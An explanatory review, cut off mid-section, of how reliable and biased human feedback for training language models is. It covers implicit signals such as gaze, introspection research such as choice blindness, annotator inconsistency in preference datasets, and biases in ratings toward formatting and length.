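# The reliability and biases of implicit human feedback and self-reported ratings

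## What are explicit and implicit feedback, and what does “reliable” mean?

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person gives when asked, such as a score out of ten, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is a signal that a computer records from a person's behaviour without asking for a judgement, such as which links they click, how they move the mouse or how long they look at a paragraph. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train their models partly on explicit feedback. Some researchers propose adding implicit signals, or using them instead, because they argue that conscious ratings don't accurately reflect what the mind was doing during reading.

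In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers and found it unclear how to collect feedback efficiently, effectively and without bias, especially where preferences are highly subjective.

### From a choice to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself make it helpful. Developers usually address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) divide into three steps in *OASST-ETC Dataset*. First, annotators (people who judge model outputs to produce training data) read a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer. Each recorded choice is called a preference label. Next, developers use the labels to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, higher for answers that people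 would probably pick. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model does this scoring because annotators could never score so many answers themselves.

Training a reward model requires a rule that links scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

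P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding five points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as the reference. With or without a reward model, the information about what people want comes from the preference labels, so a systematic error in the labels passes into the model.

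### From written critiques to brain signals

The most deliberate kind of feedback is a written critique, in which a person explains what is wrong with an answer. It takes the most effort and gives the most detail. A rating reduces the judgement to a number. Ratings are easy to ask for, but annotators often disagree about them, and according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of RLHF, asking them to compare answers instead does not make them agree more. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a rating with only two values. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users and argued that the interface's feedback features steer people towards simple comments on performance.

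An edit falls somewhere between explicit and implicit feedback. Someone who rewrites a chatbot's draft of an email wants a better email, but the developer can also learn about the draft's faults from the changes. A click takes less thought than an edit, and a mouse movement usually takes less than a click, although *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm* (2018) describes mouse hovers as a good proxy for where people are looking. Gaze is less deliberate still, since readers can direct their eyes on purpose but mostly don't. The least deliberate signals come from the brain, for instance from electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity at the scalp. *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis, 2025) describes eye tracking as cheaper and easier to interpret than brain recording. Still, *A Survey of Reinforcement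 Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an attempt to learn a reward model from brain signals, treating them as noisy critiques.

Researchers disagree about where explicit feedback ends and implicit feedback begins. According to *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018), people give implicit feedback while pursuing their own task and may not know that a system is learning from it, whereas they give explicit feedback knowing that the system will treat it as a judgement. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) reports a classification in which explicit feedback is “consciously given” and implicit feedback includes facial expressions and remarks not directed at the system. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Meta, applies the word “implicit” to a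 heart-shaped “Love” reaction, which users of the Meta AI chatbot leave by pressing and holding on a message and selecting the heart. Both of the other definitions would make this explicit feedback, so it is worth checking what a team recorded before accepting its label.

### How many users rate answers?

Search engine users rarely give explicit feedback because it interrupts them, according to *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020). The paper notes that implicit signals, such as clicks and time on a page, are far more plentiful and cost less to collect, but are noisy and sometimes biased. Search engines and recommender systems were developed using such signals. Chatbots have less to work with because their users seldom click on links, and when they do, it is hard to know what the click means. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) describe this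 problem in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, and it explains the interest in mouse and eye movements as feedback.

Chang and colleagues also write that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They took this often-repeated figure from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which gives no data for it and cites only a May 2024 blog post from Nebuly. Nebuly sells tools for analysing how people use language models, so it has an interest in explicit feedback looking scarce. In February 2025, the notice for a Nebuly talk, AI Accelerator Institute's *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly*, gave a lower figure of “less than 1%”.

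Explicit feedback is clearly rare, but the better figures measure ratings per message or conversation, not the share of users who ever rate an answer, which the 1–3% figure purports to give. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 developers, all of whom had made more than ten requests, clicked a thumb on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 2% of conversations. At Meta, Han and colleagues found a Love reaction on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Neither team reports the share of users who ever rate an answer. That share could be much higher, because it would include a user who rates one answer in a year, while that single rating would barely affect the rate per message.

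The scarcity of explicit feedback would matter less if the few users who give it were typical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on thumbs data from Claude, warns that these users are self-selected and may click mostly when an answer was notably good or bad. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports that explicit feedback on recommendations over-represents more expressive users.

Follow-up messages are a far more plentiful source of feedback than thumbs. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the sentiment of the developers' follow-up messages and found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of all turns, more than 13 times the rate of thumbs. Nearly all of it was negative, presumably because satisfied developers just carried on working. To use these messages as feedback, a person or model has to infer what each one implies about the previous answer. When two of the researchers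 labelled a sample by hand, the automatic label matched theirs 75% of the time.

### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker is a camera with software that estimates, many times a second, which point on a screen a person is looking at. When people read, their eyes pause briefly on one spot (a fixation) and then jump to another (a saccade). They take in visual information only during fixations.

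Researchers calculate several reading measures from the fixations. Suppose a reader's eyes land on the word “ambiguous” for 220 milliseconds, jump back to an earlier word for 150, return to “ambiguous” for 180 and then move on to the right. The first fixation duration for “ambiguous” is 220 milliseconds. Its total reading time is 400, over two fixations. Its go-past time is 550, because that measure also includes time spent rereading earlier text before the eyes move past the word.

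To measure gaze on anything larger than a word, researchers divide the screen into areas of interest, such as the box that holds each answer. Dwell time is the total time the eyes rest on a word or inside an area. Chang and colleagues used this method with 59 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Software estimated each person's gaze from an ordinary webcam about every tenth of a second and, when the gaze fell inside an answer box, recorded which character was there. At that rate, a 220-millisecond fixation produces about two records. A webcam is therefore better suited to measuring dwell time on a whole answer than to measuring gaze on single words, which requires laboratory equipment. That equipment is expensive, so some researchers use synthetic gaze, meaning eye-movement measures that a model predicts from the text alone.

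Even a perfect eye tracker would leave some doubt about which words a reader took in. Readers see most sharply the word they are looking at, but *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) stresses that they also pick up information from neighbouring words. Their accuracy in recognising letters falls off at different rates to the left and right.

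### Reliability, validity and bias

In measurement theory, reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions, which is narrower than the everyday sense of deserving trust. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, whereas random choices would be expected to match at most 50% of the time. With so few comparisons, the underlying rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, but it is clearly well below 100%.

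Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. For example, a developer would like a Love reaction (a heart) on Meta's AI to mean that the answer was good. Han and colleagues found that hearts are concentrated in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, and that people often use them to end a chat warmly. They also found that users tend not to react positively to a refusal, even when refusing was right. Hearts may therefore measure warmth quite well but only partly measure quality.

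Bias is an error that pushes many judgements the same way. A simple model keeps it apart from ordinary scatter:

observed score = true preference + shared bias + random noise

An answer might deserve 60 points out of 100 but have a confident tone that raises every rater's score by 5, which is a bias. Individual scores might also vary randomly around their average with a standard deviation of 20 points, because one rater is tired and another misread the question. Averaging over n raters divides this noise by the square root of n if their random errors are independent, but leaves the 5-point bias unchanged.

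| Raters | Noise left in the average | Shared bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 20.6 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 5 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 2 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 5 | 5.0 |

(The last column is the square root of the sum of the squared noise and the squared bias.) With ten raters, noise is still a larger problem than bias. With a hundred, the average will usually land between 61 and 69, so the developer becomes more confident in a wrong number. Repeating the measurement won't reveal the bias either. A biased measurement can be perfectly reliable, because raters who are swayed by a confident tone once will be swayed by it again.

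If raters are generous to every answer, comparing two answers removes that bias, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the gap between their scores. Comparison does not remove a bias towards one of the answers, such as the more confident one.

Machine-learning papers do not always distinguish reliability from validity. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines a label's reliability as the probability w that it reports the annotator's true preference rather than the opposite. If the annotator has an 80% chance of truly preferring answer A, and w is 0.9, the model's probability that the label favors A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. At w = 0.5 the label carries no information. w is closer to validity than to consistency, since an annotator who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent but could still have a low w.

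All these definitions assume that a true preference exists, which may not always be the case. Metz and colleagues concede that there might be no true reward function when people can judge an output only by subjective and possibly inconsistent tastes.

### Unasked for is not the same as subconscious

The case for eye tracking rests on the idea that the eyes respond during reading, while ratings come afterwards and pass through conscious reflection. Implicit feedback does not necessarily reveal subconscious processing, meaning mental processing that a person cannot report. Feedback is implicit if nobody asked for a judgement. A person who copies a paragraph into a report knows what they are doing and could explain why, and a reader may go back to a sentence on purpose to check a date. Explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up, may also be shaped by influences the person is unaware of.

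Lopez-Cardona and colleagues claim, in presenting the OASST-ETC recordings, that eye movements are less open to cognitive bias than ratings are. Testing this claim means checking whether the shared bias in the equation is smaller for gaze than for ratings. The claim could be true even if a webcam gave very noisy estimates of where people look, and in that case enough data would make up for the noise.

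The reliability of implicit feedback is awkward to test because dwell time, for example, is measured in milliseconds, and researchers have to translate it into a preference. Chang and colleagues did this by training a model on gaze and mouse records and the choices the same people made when asked. A model trained this way learns to reproduce explicit judgements, including any biases in them.

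## Can people report what they prefer?

A person can be right that they like an answer and wrong about why. Being wrong about why may do no harm in training data, because a preference label doesn't record the reason. But if people were wrong about which answer they liked, the reward model would learn the error. The most famous experiments on self-knowledge mostly test whether people know the reasons for their choices, though critics of RLHF also cite them to question the choices themselves.

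### Mistaken explanations

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one study, 52 passers-by were shown four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

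In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as “ocean–moon” and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. The word pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers (here, “Tide”) from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason, and instead said things like “My mother uses Tide”. Conversely, when a power saw ran outside the room during a film, it had no detectable effect on the audience's ratings, but 55% of the audience said that it had lowered at least one of theirs.

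Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer "why" questions from general theories about what usually causes what. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant and then estimated how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who hadn't seen the file, guessed how such details would influence a judgement. Their guesses closely matched the readers' reports, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99. The readers' reports were accurate about what influenced their judgement of the applicant's intelligence (a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects) but not about what influenced how much they liked her (−0.31). Since the people who hadn't seen the file guessed just as well in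 both cases, Nisbett and Wilson saw no sign that the readers had introspected.

The readers may still have been right about whether they liked the applicant. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own emotions and evaluations better than an observer does. Some of the older experiments they review are more troubling. In one, people afraid of snakes heard a fake recording of their heartbeat, which suggested that snakes did not alarm them. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, but did not report being less afraid. In another, students changed their opinion after writing an essay against it, then reported that they had held the new opinion a week earlier. They could state their current view but had not noticed that it had changed. An annotator might also fail to notice their standards drifting over a long session.

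### Were these fair tests?

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. They also acknowledge that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the reasons people gave may sometimes have mattered more than the influence under study. Critics later argued that the original statistical tests of the job-applicant data were inappropriate. They reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes.

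In a 2014 review of supposedly unconscious influences on decisions, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that many such findings rest on weak tests of awareness. In their view, a good test is given promptly, covers the information that actually drove the decision, and is sensitive enough to detect what the person knows. The question put to shoppers in the stocking study was arguably about the wrong thing. Suppose a shopper examines the pairs from left to right and switches to each new pair unless it seems worse than the current favourite. If the pairs are identical, the shopper always ends up with the right-most one. A shopper who says "I went by quality" has described this rule correctly, because position affected the choice only by setting the order of inspection. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that a habit of shopping around might explain the effect.

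*Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* (Hurlburt, 1990) treats Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of how polarised the debate on introspection had become. Ericsson and Simon held that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. People can report what they are currently attending to, for example by thinking aloud as they solve a problem. If asked afterwards about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. By this standard, “Which answer do you prefer?”, asked while both answers are on the screen, is a much safer question than “How much did the tone affect you?”

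### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues devised a way to catch individual people giving mistaken explanations. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed immediately in 46 of 354 usable trials (13%). Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the total was at most 26%. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness". In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues presented choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they thought had been widely cited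 but had not led to a lasting programme of experiments.

People explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some praised features that only the substituted face had. Others described the face they had originally picked, so they must have kept some memory of it. One person, for example, praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph in front of them.

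The experiment shows that people can sincerely give reasons for a choice they never made, but not that their original choice misrepresented their taste. Participants may have barely preferred either face and so had little reason to keep track of their choice, although similarity between the faces made no difference to how often they noticed the switch. The same laboratory later switched foods and teas that people had just chosen by taste or smell. People noticed at most a third of these switches overall, and at most half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

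Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) produced the reverse error in *The right face at the wrong place*. When people reached the face they wanted through an incorrect action, they rejected it with very high confidence. People seem to work out what they chose partly from what they remember doing. The mistaken rejections also changed their later preferences.

### Giving reasons can change the rating

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested whether analysing a preference changes it. They had 49 students rate strawberry jams and asked some of them to analyse why they felt as they did. Those students agreed less with expert ratings than the others did. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course, and both exercises moved their choices further from expert advice.

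According to *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, JoVE's teaching guide to the jam experiment, the likely cause is that introspection drew attention to noticeable but irrelevant features. A student may like a jam for its overall taste but find it easier to write about the lumps, and then adjust the rating to fit the written reason.

Agreement with experts is an odd standard for a matter of taste, since a student who disagrees with a jam expert isn't necessarily mistaken. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that thinking about reasons might make a view better informed and less impulsive. They therefore used a standard closer to people's own interests, which was how satisfied they later were with what they chose. Students who had to explain their feelings before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it some weeks later than students who didn't have to.

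These experiments are more relevant to training data than the stockings study because asking for reasons changed the ratings themselves, not just the explanations. Developers sometimes check quality by asking annotators to justify their labels. If the jam result also holds for chatbot answers, asking annotators for a justification before they choose could change the label. Unexplained ratings aren't better in general, since someone comparing two proofs or two pieces of medical advice has good reason to analyse them first.

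### Is there always a preference to report?

The discussion so far has assumed that people have preferences, whether or not they report them well. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions that assumption for RLHF, drawing on two older ideas from the social sciences.

The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they gave to the same questions at another time. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Offering "I don't know" as an option can dramatically change the distribution of answers to a survey.

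The other idea is that people often construct a preference when asked for it. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people build an answer from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than carrying a complete ranking of options in their heads. In 1971, he and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown that people may choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. If people had a single stored ranking, their choices and prices should match. Chatbot developers use both choices and numerical scores, so they cannot assume that the two will agree.

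A constructed preference still carries information. If someone picks answer A in 75% of the contexts in which they compare it with B, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is a weak preference for A and that a developer could defensibly train on it. Someone with a non-attitude has no underlying preference, so their varying answers provide no such information. The two cases are distinct in theory but hard to tell apart from people's answers, since in both a person may answer the same question differently.

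### The same annotator, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the replies out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored prompts for harmfulness on a similar scale. The researchers used a language model's numerical representations of the prompts to find pairs with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%).

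Both percentages probably overstate how often annotators contradicted themselves. In PRISM, almost all the inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 of the 136 also had identical replies. Some of the other score differences may have reflected real differences between the replies.

The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers concluded that the two prompts deserved different scores in four of these pairs because one was more harmful. For example, a request for students' personal details is more invasive than a question about how a school records grades. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, annotators rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 106 cases. These judgements are correct, but they meet the 15-point test for inconsistency. If they are not counted as inconsistent, the inconsistency rate falls from 35.7%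 to about 20%.

The best evidence comes from the three pairs that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown.

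The average scores for these pairs show which inconsistencies would disappear with more annotators. Two questions about reverse-engineering an app divided many individuals, with 22% of annotators scoring them more than 30 points apart. But the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual differences cancelled out. The averages for the two reactor prompts were 79.6 and 64.7. That gap is a bias in the sense of the earlier equation, and recruiting more annotators would not remove it. (It assumes that the two prompts really are equally harmful, which someone who knows about reactors might dispute.)

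#### The median annotator

The paper's most alarming figure is that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, almost three times the pooled rate of 19.9%. A few very consistent people supplying most of the pairs could explain the gap, because the pooled rate gives more weight to people who supplied more pairs and the median does not. An appendix makes that explanation unlikely, since it reports that in earlier drafts only 26.55% of PRISM annotators had even one inconsistent pair. If that figure is right, most annotators had none, and the median rate in that set would be zero.

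The same appendix analyses a much larger set of 43,933 PRISM pairs with the same similarity threshold. Of these pairs, 54.9% were inconsistent, and 1,388 of 1,396 annotators had at least one inconsistent pair. The median of 56.4% almost certainly comes from this set. The paper does not explain why the set is 64 times larger, but PRISM's design may be the reason. Annotators scored several models' replies to the same opening message, so matching on the prompt alone would pair good replies with bad ones. An annotator who reasonably scored a good reply 80 and a bad one 40 would then count as inconsistent. The 56.4% is therefore poor evidence for the paper's conclusion that the typical annotator gives conflicting scores more than half the time.

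#### Four types of response

To explain the inconsistencies, Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical, and sorted them into four types.

| Type | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but gives a score anyway | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to “Hello”, scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The annotator builds a preference from whatever stands out | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
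| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads the reply or misunderstands the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that just repeats the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view that has not yet settled | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a statement about people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 |

The three scores in the “Hello” example form three inconsistent pairs, so one annotator's view of one greeting may account for three of the 44 cases. That annotator may also have had a preference. PRISM's annotators saw several replies to an opening message, so a 10 might have meant that another model's greeting was much nicer.

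Even if the 44 cases were independent, the true share of non-attitudes among such inconsistencies could be anywhere from about 42% to 70%. The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the content, and then found that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk were non-attitudes. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently and that they could not observe what annotators were thinking. Because they selected only inconsistent ratings, the 57% is not an estimate of how many ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes.

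#### Majority labels that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms, removing the less consistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. This would matter even to a developer who doesn't care about individual annotators, because models are often trained on the majority label.

The calculation measures inconsistency differently. For each annotator, the researchers calculated how much the scores varied across all prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation expected from the same number of that annotator's ratings picked at random. A low ratio counts as consistent. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so an annotator who carefully separates a request for help from a request for instructions will look less consistent than one who gives everything about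 self-harm a 95.

That might help explain another of the paper's findings, that annotators with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The paper interprets this as a sign that unstable annotators are biased towards permissiveness. It could equally mean that some people treat a whole theme as dangerous, so their scores are high and vary little.

To get majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at random and took their majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be about 11%, and the published 18.6% may come from adding the two results. Since choosing the less consistent half also flips labels, some of the flipping probably comes from changing who votes on close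 cases. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how much. The researchers leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

### Could it just be carelessness or noise?

A simpler explanation for the inconsistencies is that annotators weren't paying attention. Someone who clicks through a hundred greetings for money may carelessly give one of them a 10, even if they have no trouble knowing what they prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and type of content. This is a good answer for the reactor prompts, where the average moved in one direction, but a weaker one for “Hello”, since a person can pass an attention check and still stop concentrating when a greeting comes up. The score is useless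 to the developer in either case, but better pay or shorter sessions might fix carelessness, while they wouldn't help if annotators have no opinion about a greeting.

Another objection is that statisticians already have tools for unreliable raters. The Bradley–Terry model can include a separate error rate for each annotator, and more elaborate models can also account for some items being harder than others. The authors agree that such models could in principle fit the patterns they found, but argue that the four types of response need different treatment. A developer should discard a non-attitude, ask a better question where people construct preferences, and fix the instructions where people misunderstand the task. A model that treats all of these as noise might predict the labels well without showing which remedy to use. The authors add that standard noise models handle errors poorly when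 they systematically favor one direction, although their evidence that inconsistent annotators make such errors is the ambiguous 13-point difference.

### Choice blindness with chatbot answers

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the face experiment to the annotation of chatbot answers. Fifty people recruited online each chose the better answer in 20 pairs. After four of the 20 choices, the next page labeled the rejected answer as the participant's selection and asked them to justify it. Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never reported one.

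The justifications suggest that people remembered more than this. In 69 of the 200 trials (34.5%), the participant described the answer they had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. In 42 trials (21%) they described the swapped answer as though they had chosen it, and in another 71 they wrote something too vague to trace, such as “Good response. I like it”. Clear cases of inventing reasons for the wrong answer were therefore less common than clear traces of the right one. (Language models did the initial sorting of the justifications.)

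Wu presents the result as a challenge to the assumption that annotators have stable preferences. The evidence for this is only indirect, because the experiment never asked people to choose again. An ordinary annotation tool saves the label when the person clicks, so the label would still be correct if the person missed a swap on the next page. These tools also often keep both answers in view, whereas Wu's participants saw only one after choosing. The experiment does show that a written justification is a poor check on a label, since most people will justify the opposite label if a page presents it as theirs.

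Wu also measured how much damage unstable labels could do by training reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. In a model with 86 million parameters, reversing about 16% of labels halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. In a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap took about 33%. Reversing labels had little effect on accuracy, the usual measure of quality, which is how often the reward model agrees with human choices. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

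When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest difference, much of the signal remained, but reversing the 30% with the smallest difference nearly destroyed it. Annotators probably also make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but Wu's test is harsher than real life because it reversed every label in the group. Annotators who were guessing would still get about half of them right.

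### How often do annotators repeat their choices?

The most direct way to test whether a preference is stable is to ask the same person again. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used RLHF datasets rarely allow this, because the same person seldom rates the same output twice. They estimate that repeating 5% of the annotations in a task with 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each would add only $250 to the $5,000 budget.

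*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which found 68% agreement after three days, also recorded how strongly people preferred an answer the first time. They chose the same side again in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%) when the preference was slight, and in 34 of 46 (74%) when it was stronger. The groups are too small to estimate the gap precisely, but its direction is unsurprising. The researchers later tested their models only on pairs in which people had rated one answer “much better”. The answers in this study varied in how they used the chatbot's memory of the person, which is a matter of personal taste, so people may be more consistent about factual accuracy.

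People seem more consistent when the question is not about what they like. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two model responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order. The paper reports that every new rating was within one point of the original. This is a lenient test, since two random ratings on a five-point scale would fall within one point of each other about half the time, but random raters would be very unlikely to pass it on every repeat.

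Group preferences can also be stable when individual ones are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences about where advertisements should appear in chatbot responses, then repeatedly split the judgements into random halves and estimated the group's preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones.

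A standard result in measurement theory, the Spearman–Brown formula, shows how this is compatible with shaky individual judgements. If two single judgements of the same items correlate at r, then two averages of k judgements each will correlate at

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When single judgements correlate at only 0.3, averages of 75 judgements correlate at 0.97. A developer who wants to know what people prefer overall can therefore learn a lot from annotators who often contradict themselves, if enough of them judge each item. Preference datasets often have only one judgement per pair, although a reward model can still average out some noise across similar pairs. A developer who wants to personalise a chatbot for one user cannot average over many people. A high split-half reliability also does not show whether annotators share a bias.

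## Which biases distort explicit ratings?

Since averaging over many annotators leaves shared biases in place, a developer needs to know which biases annotators share and how large they are.

### When is taste an error?

Whether a preference for attractive answers is a bias depends on the question raters were asked. Choosing an answer for its neat headings is a mistake if the question was which answer is more accurate, but reasonable if it was which answer they would rather receive. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators compared answers to coding prompts and judged which would better suit a described user. They were told that correctness was not the criterion, so a label favouring a pleasant but wrong answer isn't a mistake in that study.

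Most preference data comes from questions that leave the criteria vague. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group to score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group to check the same answers for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The scores are a fair record of what people liked, but they are biased if a developer uses them to measure accuracy.

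Suppose a developer does want accuracy, and answer A is better than answer B by 0.3 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Raters who judged accuracy alone would choose A 57% of the time. Now suppose that B is better laid out, and that this is worth 0.5 to the average rater. The gap becomes 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.2)) ≈ 45%

A developer could try to correct this by asking more people and going with the majority. The table gives the chance that the majority picks A, the better answer.

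| Raters | Judging accuracy alone | Swayed by B's style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 45% |
| 11 | 69% | 37% |
| 101 | 93% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With unbiased raters, a bigger panel makes the right verdict more certain. With the style bias, it makes the wrong verdict more certain.

### Formatting and length

A style advantage of 0.5 means that the better-presented of two equally good answers wins 62% of the time. Real preference data contains effects of about that size. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a collection that developers use to train reward models. When only one answer used list-style formatting, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, an advantage of 0.64. Answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time, an advantage of 0.18.

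Those figures don't isolate the effect of style, because a formatted answer may also be better organised or more complete. The paper also describes the choices as human, although Skywork includes some comparisons that language models wrote or labelled. To better isolate each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as length or jargon, and then rewrite the result without the exaggeration. The model had written both versions, so they differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

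Lists did well in this test too. Models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and human raters favoured structure about as often as the reward models did. But across all five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the average correlation was slightly negative with human choices (−0.12) and positive with a strong reward model's choices (+0.36). Since people liked lists, they must on the whole have leaned against the other four features.

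People may not like padding or jargon in themselves, but a model trained on preference data still learns to reward them. A likely reason is that longer and more technical answers often contain more information, and length is easier for a model to detect than usefulness. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by adding training pairs in which the losing answer exaggerated a feature such as jargon. On average, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs. Disagreement rose slightly for structure and flattery, where the reward models had not been exaggerating the human preference.

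The best-known attempt to separate style from content uses Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models with a Bradley–Terry model, and in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) its operators added terms for style:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + c × (difference in style)

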